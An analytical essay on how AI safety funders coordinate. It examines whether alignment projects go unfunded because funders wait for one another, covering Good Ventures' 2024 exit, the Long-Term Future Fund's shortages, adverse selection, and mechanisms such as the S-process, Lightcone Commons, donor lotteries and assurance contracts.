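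Good Ventures' response to small donors would be the easiest part to measure. Coefficient Giving's staff could record the grant they intended to recommend for a project before learning what others had given, then compare it with the grant they did recommend. Donors could then estimate *d* from the differences over a few dozen projects.

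## Have alignment projects gone unfunded because each funder waited for another?

Nobody appears to have documented an alignment project that went unfunded purely because several willing funders each waited for another to pay. Many projects have gone unfunded, but where anything is known about why, another explanation fits at least as well. The funder may have thought the work was poor, worried about its own reputation, lacked staff to review the application, or had a private reason to decline.

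Applicants can rarely tell these apart. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, talked to several AI safety donors and gathered that they saw better uses for their money, but its head could not work out their criteria. Outsiders' guesses are also unreliable. Luke Muehlhauser, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, described a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team funds and why, especially in AI.

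### Telling the five reasons apart

A funder was only waiting for others if it would have paid had it known that nobody else would, which is the test used in the earlier discussion of waiting. A funder that declined for any of the other four reasons would still not have paid.

| Why the funder did not pay | If it had known that nobody else would | Evidence that would mark this reason |
|---|---|---|
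| It was waiting for another funder | It would have paid | At least two funders' records show that each would have paid alone, or one pays soon after another publicly refuses |
| It saw better uses for the money | It would still have declined | An assessment puts the project below the funder's standard, whatever others were giving |
| It feared for its reputation | It would still have declined, but hoped that someone else would pay | It refuses a whole subject or community, including projects it thinks are good |
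| It had too few staff | It would still not have assessed the project in time | Projects with one possible funder wait as long as projects with several |
| It had a private reason | It would still have declined | A legal limit, a tax rule or confidential information about the applicant |

Disagreements about merit aren't only about bad proposals, because a funder with a limited budget also turns down work it likes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives lightly fictionalised examples of grants the fund narrowly made or refused. The fund expected that more donations would let it pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

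Some donors' private reasons for declining to fund a project are ordinary legal ones. *We need unhobbled donors* explains that American donors get no tax deduction for giving to groups that can lobby without limit, and that nobody may give a political campaign more than $7,000. A donor with such a reason may admire the project but never intend to fund it.

Fear for reputation is the reason for not funding a project that is easiest to confuse with waiting. In both cases the funder hopes that someone else will pay, and the two lead to different decisions only when nobody else does.

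### After the FTX Future Fund collapsed

The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had quickly become a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemics. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some of the fund's grantees had already made plans around money that never arrived or that they later had to return.

Open Philanthropy reported in its 2024 review of its work that it stepped in to help some of these organisations. It also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, and found strong projects among them. Nobody appears to have published a full list of the grants that other funders replaced, or how quickly they did so.

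Open Philanthropy had simpler reasons to hold back than the hope that another funder would go first, though that temptation was obvious with so many grantees approaching the same few funders at once. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, and it paused new commitments to work on catastrophic risks until early 2023. After FTX collapsed, it also raised the standard that such grants had to meet, and in 2023 it expanded its staff in this area more than its grants. A good project could therefore face a pause and then a higher standard even if no funder was waiting for another.

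Open Philanthropy also noted that it could find better grants once the Future Fund was gone. It planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good projects. This is the reverse of offsetting, since one funder was moving towards a gap left by another.

Moskovitz later admitted that he had counted on other funders. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's June 2024 announcement about Good Ventures, he wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with several large donors, and that he became fixated on the problem again as soon as FTX disappeared. He regretted the lost time. But he seems to have neglected the search for more donors rather than any particular grant.

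### Good Ventures' exit in 2024

That June, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It told the affected grantees but published no list. The foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and said that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

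Good Ventures' reasons for withdrawing support are disputed. It said that pursuing so many strategies had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on those its leaders believed in and had time for. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost support, thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and did not want it to affect their public reputation. Moskovitz first replied that the point about reputation was basically right, then withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He argued that "reputation" was too narrow a word, because funding the work also used up energy, attention and political influence and caused stress. He was less willing to accept these burdens for work that had not convinced him, and he had disagreed with the results of Open Philanthropy's grants too often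 to trust its judgement by default.

None of these accounts describes a funder waiting for another. Good Ventures thought it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. It hoped other donors would take some of them on, but did not make its exit depend on that. Moskovitz wrote that he would rather forgo potential value than continue as before.

The missing list may still have caused something similar to waiting. A donor who believed Good Ventures was still funding an area had a reason to stay out of it, and several people asked for the list so they could see where their money had become more useful. Commenters pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds.

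#### Digital minds

Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new area, but Good Ventures was not planning to fund it. Moskovitz said he did not object to the research and thought it needed little money. He hoped for a funder who would also join the intellectual and public debate about it.

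Other donors replaced only part of the money, at least at first. In an answer to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, posted a few months after the announcement, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that the group had lost significant funding for this work. It had raised some money elsewhere but had no long-term commitments. By 2026 Longview Philanthropy had a fund for digital minds. Good Ventures was willing to support the subject again by 1 October 2025, a little over 15 months after it withdrew.

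Some animal welfare groups found a replacement funder much faster, though their case is not evidence about alignment donors. Within a few months, the Navigation Fund had agreed to fill the gaps at Wild Animal Initiative and the Shrimp Welfare Project through 2026. Open Philanthropy had provided 80 to 90 per cent of the shrimp group's money. The groups may have found funding faster because one large donor already wanted to support their work. If several donors would each have paid a small sum, waiting for one another could have left it unpaid for 15 months, but no donor has said publicly that they would have funded digital minds work on their own.

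#### Right-of-centre AI policy

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund American political work that was even close to right of centre, and said that people at the organisation and close to it had told him how reluctant it was. One reply called this false. Others pointed to Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration, and to a 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice programme. These grants show that it did not object to conservative groups in general, but none of them concerned AI, and the 2021 grant predates the 2024 exit.

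In the October 2025 update, Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case, which implies that Good Ventures had previously ruled some of them out. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it could by then send such projects to other donors. The related worry that funding partisan groups alienates the other side has persisted. Garrison (2026) was still arguing against it in November, in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, and recommended supporting right-wing groups focused on AI risk too. Funders who hold back because they fear polarisation are not trying to save money by letting other funders pay.

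#### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference venue in Berkeley and LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Habryka called the new policy a blacklist. He thought Open Philanthropy could no longer judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, because Good Ventures had ruled out a whole community and its methods. Moskovitz answered that he could not know every grantee, so he had needed a broad rule. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if supporting it would do good on balance.

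This is the clearest case of a funder refusing a project for reasons other than its expected results. It is unclear how much of the lost money Lightcone replaced, or who provided it. By August 2026 Moskovitz was contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's newly launched grantmaking platform. The platform charges funders 3 per cent of what they give through it, plus 2 per cent for the evaluators. His contribution is a partial return in a different form, since most of his money goes to projects that he can inspect before he pays.

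### Small and urgent grants

According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Few large foundations can justify spending much staff time on a grant of that size, and applicants often need an answer quickly.

When the fund ran short of money in 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh calculated that it needed $6.2 million for the next six months, about $1 million a month for grants plus some running costs. Even with Open Philanthropy's match, they expected it to fall $4.1 million short. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed for it. Habryka, also a fund manager, reported that good applications were stuck for lack of money. Many came from people who had just finished a research training programme and wanted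 to continue their projects. By mid-September, donations and the match had raised the fund's monthly budget to about $550,000.

The managers had read these applications and liked them, so neither a staff shortage nor doubt about the projects held the fund back. The fund was not waiting for another funder, though its own donors may have been. Habryka advised people to give immediately because he expected more and larger funders to appear by December. A donor who shared that expectation had a reason to keep her money, which would have hurt people who needed a grant in September. But no donor is known to have reasoned this way, and the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrency would have reduced donations anyway.

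Three years later the fund had the opposite problem. EA Funds stopped making grants for two months in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund faced further delays while its future was being settled. The fund closed that August with about $3.7 million unspent. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had found more valuable things to do with their time. Some of the grants that most excited the fund's head, such as those to individuals, companies and groups close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time he had let those risks limit what he would consider.

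The fund forwarded almost every application it had permission to share to Lightcone Commons, which planned to announce its first round of grants on 23 October. Someone who applied in June would have waited more than four months while the fund had money in the bank. Limited staff time and institutional caution explain that delay. EA Funds has since set up a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team to make early-stage grants quickly.

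### Projects that other funders turned down

A Long-Term Future Fund manager warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) against assuming that a good project lacks money because every other funder is waiting. The risk is adverse selection, which here means that the projects still looking for money include an unusually large share that other funders examined and rejected.

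The manager gave anonymised examples. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common there. Another applicant had received an earlier grant and produced no results and no explanation. In other cases the fund had found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or serious misconduct. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list was that the applicant's previous results had been mediocre.

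A made-up example shows how much another funder's refusal should matter. Suppose one proposal in five is good, and a careful reviewer approves 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad. Out of 100 proposals, she approves 16 good ones and 16 bad ones, so each proposal she approves has an even chance of being good. If an equally careful reviewer, working independently, had already assessed those 32, he would on average have rejected 3.2 of the good ones and 12.8 of the bad.

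| What she knows about a proposal she likes | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| Nobody else has reviewed it | 50% |
| It has no money, and there is an even chance that one other funder reviewed it | 40% |
| One other funder rejected it on merit | 20% |
| Two other funders rejected it on merit | 6% |

The 6 per cent figure is too low if the two other funders tend to make the same mistakes, because the second rejection then adds little information to the first. If they refused because of reputation or tax, she learns nothing about the project's quality, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Her estimate therefore depends on why the others declined, which she usually does not know. The manager gave several reasons for keeping rejections private: explaining them takes time, can expose confidential information, may deter good applicants, and can lead other funders to copy a judgement that was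 only a guess. But other funders often did not even ask whether the fund had seen a project.

Some donors funded projects without waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund because they were confident that it would have funded the same projects, only more slowly. But the fund had already rejected some of these projects, and its managers doubted that others would have met its standard.

Funders can also be too cautious. The same manager once delayed a grant over minor concerns about an applicant, and another funder paid in the meantime, apparently without making the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to matter. A commenter from Manifund argued that funders should accept many failures to catch a rare success. If 100 projects include one worth 1,000, four that do 100 of harm each and 95 that achieve nothing, funding them all produces a net gain of 600. If they include two worth 1,000 each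 and three that do 1,000 of harm each, funding them all produces a net loss of 1,000, and screening becomes essential. The commenter thought the first case was closer to reality. Another commenter pointed out that a bad grant can do harm as well as waste money, for instance by paying someone combative to represent the field in public.

Fear of adverse selection can also leave a good project unfunded. If every funder assumes from the others' silence that they reviewed the project and rejected it, nobody may review it. None of the funders is trying to save money at the others' expense, and any of them could correct the mistake with a short message saying that it had never reviewed the project.

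### The nearest cases to pure waiting

People who organise grant rounds believe that waiting is common. "In nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last," according to Lightcone Commons. Manifold's *How to spend 100x more on safety* lists "funder chicken" among the pitfalls of grants. Neither names a project that suffered from it. Lightcone Commons also has an interest in the problem because it offers a remedy, but its staff have had unusual opportunities to watch funders decide, having built software that funders used to distribute more than $100 million.

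There is therefore no documented case of pure waiting among alignment funders, but two episodes come close. One is the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage in 2023, if some of its donors were waiting for larger donors to give. The other is Open Philanthropy's decision, around spring 2023 and after six months of delay, not to pay for the development of Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner of Lightcone Commons that Habryka's team built to let more donors give through a shared process. Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy might reasonably have thought that Jaan Tallinn was better placed to pay, since he was already using the team's work to give away his own money.

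If Open Philanthropy would have funded the project had Tallinn refused, it was relying on him to pay. But Habryka also had a strong impression that its staff considered the project a waste of time and money, in which case they would have declined whatever Tallinn did. Only Open Philanthropy's own records could show which explanation is right.

Finding no cases is weak evidence that waiting is rare. A funder that held back hoping someone else would pay has little reason to say so, and can usually give another reason that is also true. The other four causes leave more traces because funders have to explain legal limits, staff shortages and policy changes to their applicants.

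### What a gap in funding costs

A project can suffer even if a funder eventually pays. Nobody seems to have measured this for alignment research, but there is good evidence from American biomedicine. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories that depend on the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. An R01 lasts four or five years, after which the laboratory has to apply for renewal. Among laboratories whose grants were renewed, the study compared those whose money arrived on time with those that waited more than 30 days. Over a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 came that late.

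In laboratories with a single R01, the delay made staff 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of almost 40 per cent. The effect lasted for at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while faculty members, who have more secure contracts, showed no effect. About half of the people who lost US employment because of the delays appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

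Staff in laboratories with more than one R01 suffered no measurable harm, which supports the researchers' explanation that a laboratory with no other large grant cannot pay salaries during the gap. One laboratory head told them about a technician who had started another job by the time the renewal came through.

Alignment groups resemble the single-grant laboratories if they rely on one funder and have small reserves. But their staff may have better alternatives, including safety jobs at AI companies, so a researcher who leaves a nonprofit is not necessarily lost to the field. The comparison does not apply to new projects that have yet to hire anyone.

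Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that most of the harm comes early. If the same is true of alignment groups, shortening a funding decision from six months to three would prevent few departures. A small grant to cover salaries, paid within the first few weeks, would probably prevent more.

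## Can donors agree on grants through a shared allocation process?

Funders who like the same projects can state their priorities in one place before any of them pays. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has done this for years with a procedure called the S-process. In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the procedure to any large donor. Both procedures make it hard for two funders to pay for the same thing by accident, but they do less about a funder who would rather someone else paid.

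### How the S-process works

The S-process begins with evaluators, whom the SFF calls recommenders. For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, given the funding the project already has. The curves normally slope downwards, because a group's first $50,000 may pay its only researcher, while its tenth $50,000 may pay for a nicer office.

Each funder then draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar. These curves determine each evaluator's share of the funder's money. The software takes the evaluators in turn, giving each one's next dollar to the project she values most, given what the others have already put in. Evaluators discuss the results and redraw their curves, so the software runs many times. The funders can still change their grants at the end.

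Suppose a funder with $200,000 trusts two evaluators, Ruth and Sam, equally, so each divides $100,000 between a research group and a training programme. Both think the research group's first dollar is worth 10 points, and that the value of the next dollar falls by one point for every $20,000 the group receives. Sam thinks the training programme's first dollar is worth 8 points, while Ruth thinks it is worth 2. Both think the value of the next dollar falls by one point for every $40,000 the programme receives.

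| Stage | Ruth's money | Sam's money | Research group has | Training programme has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $40,000 | $20,000 to the research group | $20,000 to the research group | $40,000 | $0 |
| Next $160,000 | $80,000 to the research group | $80,000 to the training programme | $120,000 | $80,000 |

Sam switches when the research group has $40,000, because another dollar there is then worth only 8 points to him. If he and Ruth had each spent $100,000 without seeing the other's choices, he would have given the research group $60,000, and the group would have ended up with $160,000. Sam would then value another dollar there at 2 points, compared with 7 at the training programme.

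The result also depends on how much money the funder trusts each person to direct. If Ruth directed $120,000 and Sam $80,000, and they took turns in proportion to their budgets, the research group would get $136,000.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons accepts anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can follow evaluators, including ones they bring themselves, choose projects on their own, or do both. Each participant submits a funding order, which ranks projects by priority for the next dollar. For example, a funder might support one project until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar given to a second project, then support both until a third looks as good.

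When several funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. Funders giving away $3 million and $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 of a $400,000 grant. If the smaller funder wanted to support only the first $200,000, they would split that part and the larger funder would pay the rest, for totals of $350,000 and $50,000.

Funders pay fees of 3 per cent to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators, so a $400,000 grant costs them $420,000. Very large funders pay less. The platform's fee covers checks on recipients and paperwork, and funders owe it even if they send the money themselves.

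Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others put up $10 million. Other donors tentatively offered about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a similar fund for AI projects. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the other offers would have totaled only about $9.3 million, too little to meet Tallinn's condition, and the round could have lost about $15 million.

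Recommendations were due on 23 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the round's grants were decided. The round may have been larger than planned, since Manifund's rough estimate for the platform in 2026 was $45 million and the second round is not due until January 2027. But a larger total would not prove that the platform had attracted new money, because Tallinn and Moskovitz were already large AI safety donors.

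The splitting rule is based only on the money each funder brings to the round. Given their initial offers, Tallinn would have paid two-thirds of the cost of a project that only he and Moskovitz wanted, although Moskovitz's Good Ventures gives far more to AI safety each year. Hoffman's argument that Good Ventures should pay most of a shared bill would also apply here.

### Hiding interest in a shared favourite

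In the earlier example, the funders with $3 million and $1 million would each pay the whole cost of the $400,000 project if they had to, but would rather not.

| | Smaller funder lists the project | Smaller funder leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Larger funder lists the project | Larger pays $300,000, smaller pays $100,000 | Larger pays $400,000 |
| Larger funder leaves it out | Smaller pays $400,000 | Nobody pays |

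If one funder lists the project, the other saves money by leaving it out. The smaller funder would save $100,000 and the larger $300,000. This is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, except that the funders can see the combined result before they commit.

If any funder changes its budget or its order, all the others may respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. Funders then have two months to send the money, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars any that fail to. If two funders both left out a shared favourite, they would see that it had no money and could put it back. A shared favourite should therefore rarely go unfunded by accident, but a funder can still hold out until the end, hoping the other gives way. If funders keep repeating the same revisions, Habryka says he will arrange a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks this very unlikely.

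Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but "good enough", and the designers do not claim that it is proof against gaming. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that participants can play honestly and do well, and that anyone who games the system will do so obviously, which defeats the purpose. He also says the SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has been an SFF recommender four times and is a paid evaluator for the new platform.

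His argument is convincing for crude gaming. A funder that follows an evaluator takes on that evaluator's whole ranking, and would have to override it to avoid paying for one popular project. Smaller misstatements are much harder to catch. In the earlier example, Sam only has to claim that the research group's first dollar is worth 7 points instead of 10. He then pays nothing towards the group, Ruth still gives it $100,000, and the training programme gets $100,000 instead of $80,000. Sam values the extra $20,000 at an average of 5.75 points per dollar at the training programme, compared with 4.5 at the research group. Evaluators often disagree by 3 points, so his claim would not be evidence of cheating.

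Complete honesty would not end free-riding either. In the earlier example, four donors with $20 each share a favourite project but have different second choices. When they give separately, they provide $16 for the favourite, though they would all prefer to give it $40. If they submit honest funding orders, each asks for equal funding for the favourite and her own second choice. All five projects then get $16, and each donor pays $4 towards the favourite, the same as without the platform.

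The reason is that Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to rank projects as if theirs were the only money in the round. Such a ranking leaves out the discount on shared projects, where each of the four donors pays only 25 cents of every dollar. If all four accounted for the discount, they would fund the favourite until another dollar there did a quarter as much good as a dollar at their second choices, and it would get $40. But a donor who did this alone would pay the full cost of the extra funding. Real funders would lose less than these four if they somewhat value one another's second choices, as many alignment funders probably do.

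### Smaller budgets and gifts outside the round

A funder can also lower its share by bringing less money to the round. Suppose the funder with $1 million brings only $500,000 and spends the rest directly on projects that no other funder likes. Its share of the $400,000 project falls from 25 to about 14 per cent, so it pays about $57,000 instead of $100,000.

More generally, if a funder brings *b*, the others bring *B*, and the projects they all want cost *C*, the funder pays *Cb*/(*b* + *B*) towards those projects. Bringing another dollar raises its bill by

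*CB*/(*b* + *B*)².

For the funder with $1 million, this is 7.5 cents. If the shared projects cost $2 million instead of $400,000, it is 37.5 cents. The rule works like a tax on money a funder brings for its pet projects, in addition to the 5 per cent fee.

Neither of the designers' replies addresses this. Funders may join or leave freely and commit nothing in advance, so they never have to explain the size of their budgets. Moskovitz's $5 million was a tiny part of his giving, and calling that gaming would be absurd. A rule based on each funder's total giving would remove the incentive, but funders would have to disclose their other grants and agree on which ones count. The rule might also drive away the largest donors.

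Lightcone Commons shows funders every application and almost every evaluation before they commit, so a funder could read these, then leave and give directly to avoid the fee. Other funders' fees would still pay the evaluators. If no other funder wants the project, the main drawback of leaving is the work of checking the recipient. Leaving is riskier when other funders also want the project, because they may not want it enough to pay for all of it.

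Donors outside the round have a different problem, because the evaluators respond to their gifts. If an outsider gives Ruth and Sam's research group $20,000 before the round, its value to Sam falls to 8 points sooner and he switches earlier. The group ends up with $130,000 instead of $120,000, and the other $10,000 in effect goes to the training programme, so the crowding-out rate is 50 cents per dollar. Outside donors therefore add most to projects that the round will reject, provided they have good reason to disagree with the evaluators.

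### Speculation grants

For the SFF's speculation grants, a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants quickly. If the main round later recommends money for the same project, the first part of that money refills the grantor's budget. Lightcone Commons has copied this scheme and calls its version direct grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round then allocates it $60,000, $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $50,000.

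Repayment makes it cheaper to fund a project before others do. If a grantor sees an 80 per cent chance of full repayment, and otherwise expects none, a $10,000 grant costs her $2,000 on average. At a 10 per cent chance, it costs her $9,000, so a grantor who wants to preserve her budget will favour projects she expects the evaluators to like. Lightcone Commons tries to weaken this incentive by encouraging funders to repay part of any grant that nearly succeeded in the round, and to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well.

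The SFF also uses speculation grants to screen applications. An application normally needs one to enter the main round on equal terms, although recommenders can make exceptions. Lightcone Commons has dropped the requirement.

The fast grants matter because the main rounds are slow. One reader of the launch announcement calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision, since rounds come every three months and applications close two months before each one. Habryka replied that the early deadline was only for the first round and that later waits would average about two months. He hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. The platform made few direct grants in its first round. The plan for later rounds is to give most successful applicants some money within one or two weeks, soon enough to keep a small group's staff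 on the payroll.

### The SFF's matching pledges

With a matching pledge, the SFF promises a group money if the group raises a set amount from others. One commenter on the Lightcone Commons announcement, who had been through an SFF round with such a pledge, understood that the software multiplied the evaluators' valuation of the grant to reflect the match.

An automatic multiplier can favour the wrong project. Suppose that, before matching, a dollar is worth 6 points at a group with one-for-one matching and 10 points at a group without it. The multiplier doubles the 6 to 12, which ranks the first group higher. But if half of the matching money would have reached that group anyway, each SFF dollar brings in only 50 cents of new money and is worth 9 points, so the second group should rank higher. Even 9 is too high if the new money would otherwise have gone to other good alignment projects.

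Lightcone Commons leaves this judgement to its evaluators, who treat a pledge like any other evidence about a grant. The commenter welcomed the change because donors would have given much of the matching money anyway. He also said it would be odd for a group to match Moskovitz's money on the platform with a grant from Coefficient Giving, since both come from the same donor. Habryka does not expect many groups to ask for matching grants, but said the platform could pay out only as the matching money arrived.

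### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The SFF's main 2026 round was worth roughly $64 million, almost twice what it granted in all of 2025. Mowshowitz thought the 2026 round had better software and much better projects than earlier ones, and would gladly have recommended far more money than it had. But he thought the process was breaking down. Even after the initial screening, recommenders faced more than 200 applications, and the SFF expected them to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if they spent no time on discussion.

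Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, but still felt short of time. He complained that the procedure made recommenders return to every application repeatedly, often for little benefit. He also found it hard to express so many conflicting considerations as a single value for the next dollar, and saw no way to avoid this without complicating the process further.

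Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their subjects. This should give each evaluator more time per project, but an unusual application may get no careful reader. The platform's staff screen every application first and give it ratings of one to five stars, which all evaluators can see. In future rounds, evaluators will also see some of their colleagues' past comments. This would help with adverse selection, because an evaluator could find out whether anyone had reviewed a project before and why they had turned it down. Sharing ratings and comments could also make evaluators less independent. For example, if the staff underrate a project, several evaluators who would have liked it may never open the application.

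The first round's evaluators were not a cross-section of the field. The seven whom Lightcone Commons had confirmed at launch included MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, its president Nate Soares, and Habryka himself. Still, no funder or evaluator can veto another's grant, so a project needs only one backer with enough money. This protects unpopular projects, but it also allows funding for a project that every other evaluator considers harmful.

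Sharing applications at least reduces the work for applicants, because one application goes by default to every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform and can serve several programmes. For example, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought also enter the main round. But sharing applications does not prevent all duplication. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns groups not to submit two plans they could not carry out together, because different funders might pay for both.

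### Pooled funds and donor lotteries

Donors who do not want to negotiate over individual grants can delegate the decisions. A team chooses the grants in a pooled fund, and a randomly selected donor chooses them in a donor lottery.

| Arrangement | Waiting | Duplicated grants | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process or Lightcone Commons | Funders can see an unfunded favourite, but may hold out | Few within a round | Several evaluators and funders, with no veto |
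| Pooled fund | Donors may wait before paying in | None within the fund | One team |
| Donor lottery | Entrants need not wait for each other | None within the pot | One donor, chosen by chance |

Once donors have paid into a pooled fund such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, its staff can make grants without asking who else will contribute. Donors may still delay paying into the fund in the hope that others will, as some of the Long-Term Future Fund's supporters may have done in 2023. A pooled fund can act quickly, but one team decides where all its money goes. If the team misjudges a kind of research, the fund's donors can correct the mistake only by giving elsewhere.

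Pooled funds can also join larger pools. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is a partner in the Alignment Project, a research programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute. UK AISI reports that the partners brought the available funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and selected 60 grantees in the first round. Applicants could seek all the partners' money with one proposal, but only one programme decided whether to fund it.

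In a donor lottery, each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of the pot, and the winner decides where all of it goes. EA Funds has run several. If 20 people put in $5,000 each, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $5,000. Lightcone Commons recommends about 50 hours of work for a funder who wants to choose projects without relying on evaluators. Twenty donors working separately would need 1,000 hours in total, but in a lottery only the winner has to do the work.

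A lottery can also remove free-riding among those who enter. If the four donors in the earlier example put their combined $80 into one, the winner cannot leave the shared favourite to the other three, because they have no money left. She gives $40 to the favourite and $40 to her own second choice. The favourite gets as much as it would under a binding agreement, but the donors don't have to negotiate and have no reason to hide their preferences. Over many lotteries, each second choice would average $10, as it would under the agreement, but in any one year three of the four second choices get nothing. Donors whose second choices need steady support may therefore refuse to enter.

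A lottery preserves a variety of views over time by choosing winners at random, whereas a pooled fund keeps the same team from year to year. But each draw leaves the decision to one person, who may know much less than a fund's staff. The winner can reduce this risk by passing the money to a fund or following an evaluator on Lightcone Commons.

Combining arrangements does not always add independent judgement. Caleb Parikh headed both of the pooled funds that offered Lightcone Commons about $4 million, and was also one of the seven evaluators.

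## Can conditional pledges and matching formulas prevent waiting and free-riding?

Refunds and conditional pledges protect donors from wasting money on a project that never starts, but donors can still hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. A matching formula called quadratic funding deals with free-riding in theory, but it needs a large pool of outside money and donors who do not cheat.

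### Pledges that bind only if the target is met

In an assurance contract, an organiser collects pledges only if their total reaches a target. Most Kickstarter campaigns work this way. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) proved in *Provision of Public Goods* that this rule alone can get a public good funded. In their model, the residents of a street want a light. Each pledges whatever she likes, and a collector buys the light if the pledges cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. If the light is worth more to the residents together than it costs, they buy it, and nobody pays more than it is worth to her.

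The proof relies on careful reasoning by the residents. Suppose the light costs $100 and is worth $60 to each of two neighbours. If both pledge nothing, neither has a reason to change, because buying the light alone would cost $100. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this outcome by assuming that nobody makes a pledge if some other pledge would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Neither neighbour will then pledge more than $60. Each can therefore work out that a pledge of less than $40 will never be enough, so both pledge more than $40. If the pledges still fall short of $100, either neighbour would gain by making up the difference.

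To reason like this, each neighbour has to know what the light is worth to the other. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption, though their result still holds if there is a little uncertainty. With more uncertainty, donors may pledge less and accept a higher risk that the project won't be funded.

The result also holds only if the project is all-or-nothing. Suppose a research group can hire one researcher for $100,000 or two for $230,000. Each of two donors values the first hire at $100,000 and the second at $70,000, so both hires are worth making. But if each donor pledges $115,000, either can cut her pledge by $100,000 and the group will still hire one researcher. She saves $100,000 and loses a hire she values at only $70,000. To prevent this, Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising the money in rounds. Once the first salary is secure, each donor can pledge $65,000 towards the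 second, and neither can cut her pledge without losing the hire.

Pledging also takes effort, even when the money is refundable. In an earlier example, a new research group needed $300,000 from each of three funders, who each valued it at $500,000. Suppose reading the proposal costs each funder $10,000 in staff time. A funder who expects the others not to pledge won't read it, and if all three expect this, none of them will pledge. Refunds make pledging safer, but they don't give funders a reason to expect the campaign to succeed.

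### Paying donors when a campaign fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed a way to overcome this pessimism. If the campaign misses its target, the organiser returns each pledge and adds a bonus. The table shows what one of the three funders gains if the bonus is $15,000, after subtracting the $10,000 of staff time.

| Funder's choice | Both others pledge | At least one other doesn't |
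|---|---|---|
| Pledge, with a refund only | $190,000 | −$10,000 |
| Pledge, with a refund and bonus | $190,000 | $5,000 |
| Do not pledge | $0 | $0 |

With the bonus, pledging is the better choice whatever she expects the others to do. Economists call this a dominant strategy, which gives the contract its name. All three funders therefore pledge, the group opens, and the organiser pays no bonus. Tabarrok compares the promise to deposit insurance, which costs nothing if it prevents a bank run.

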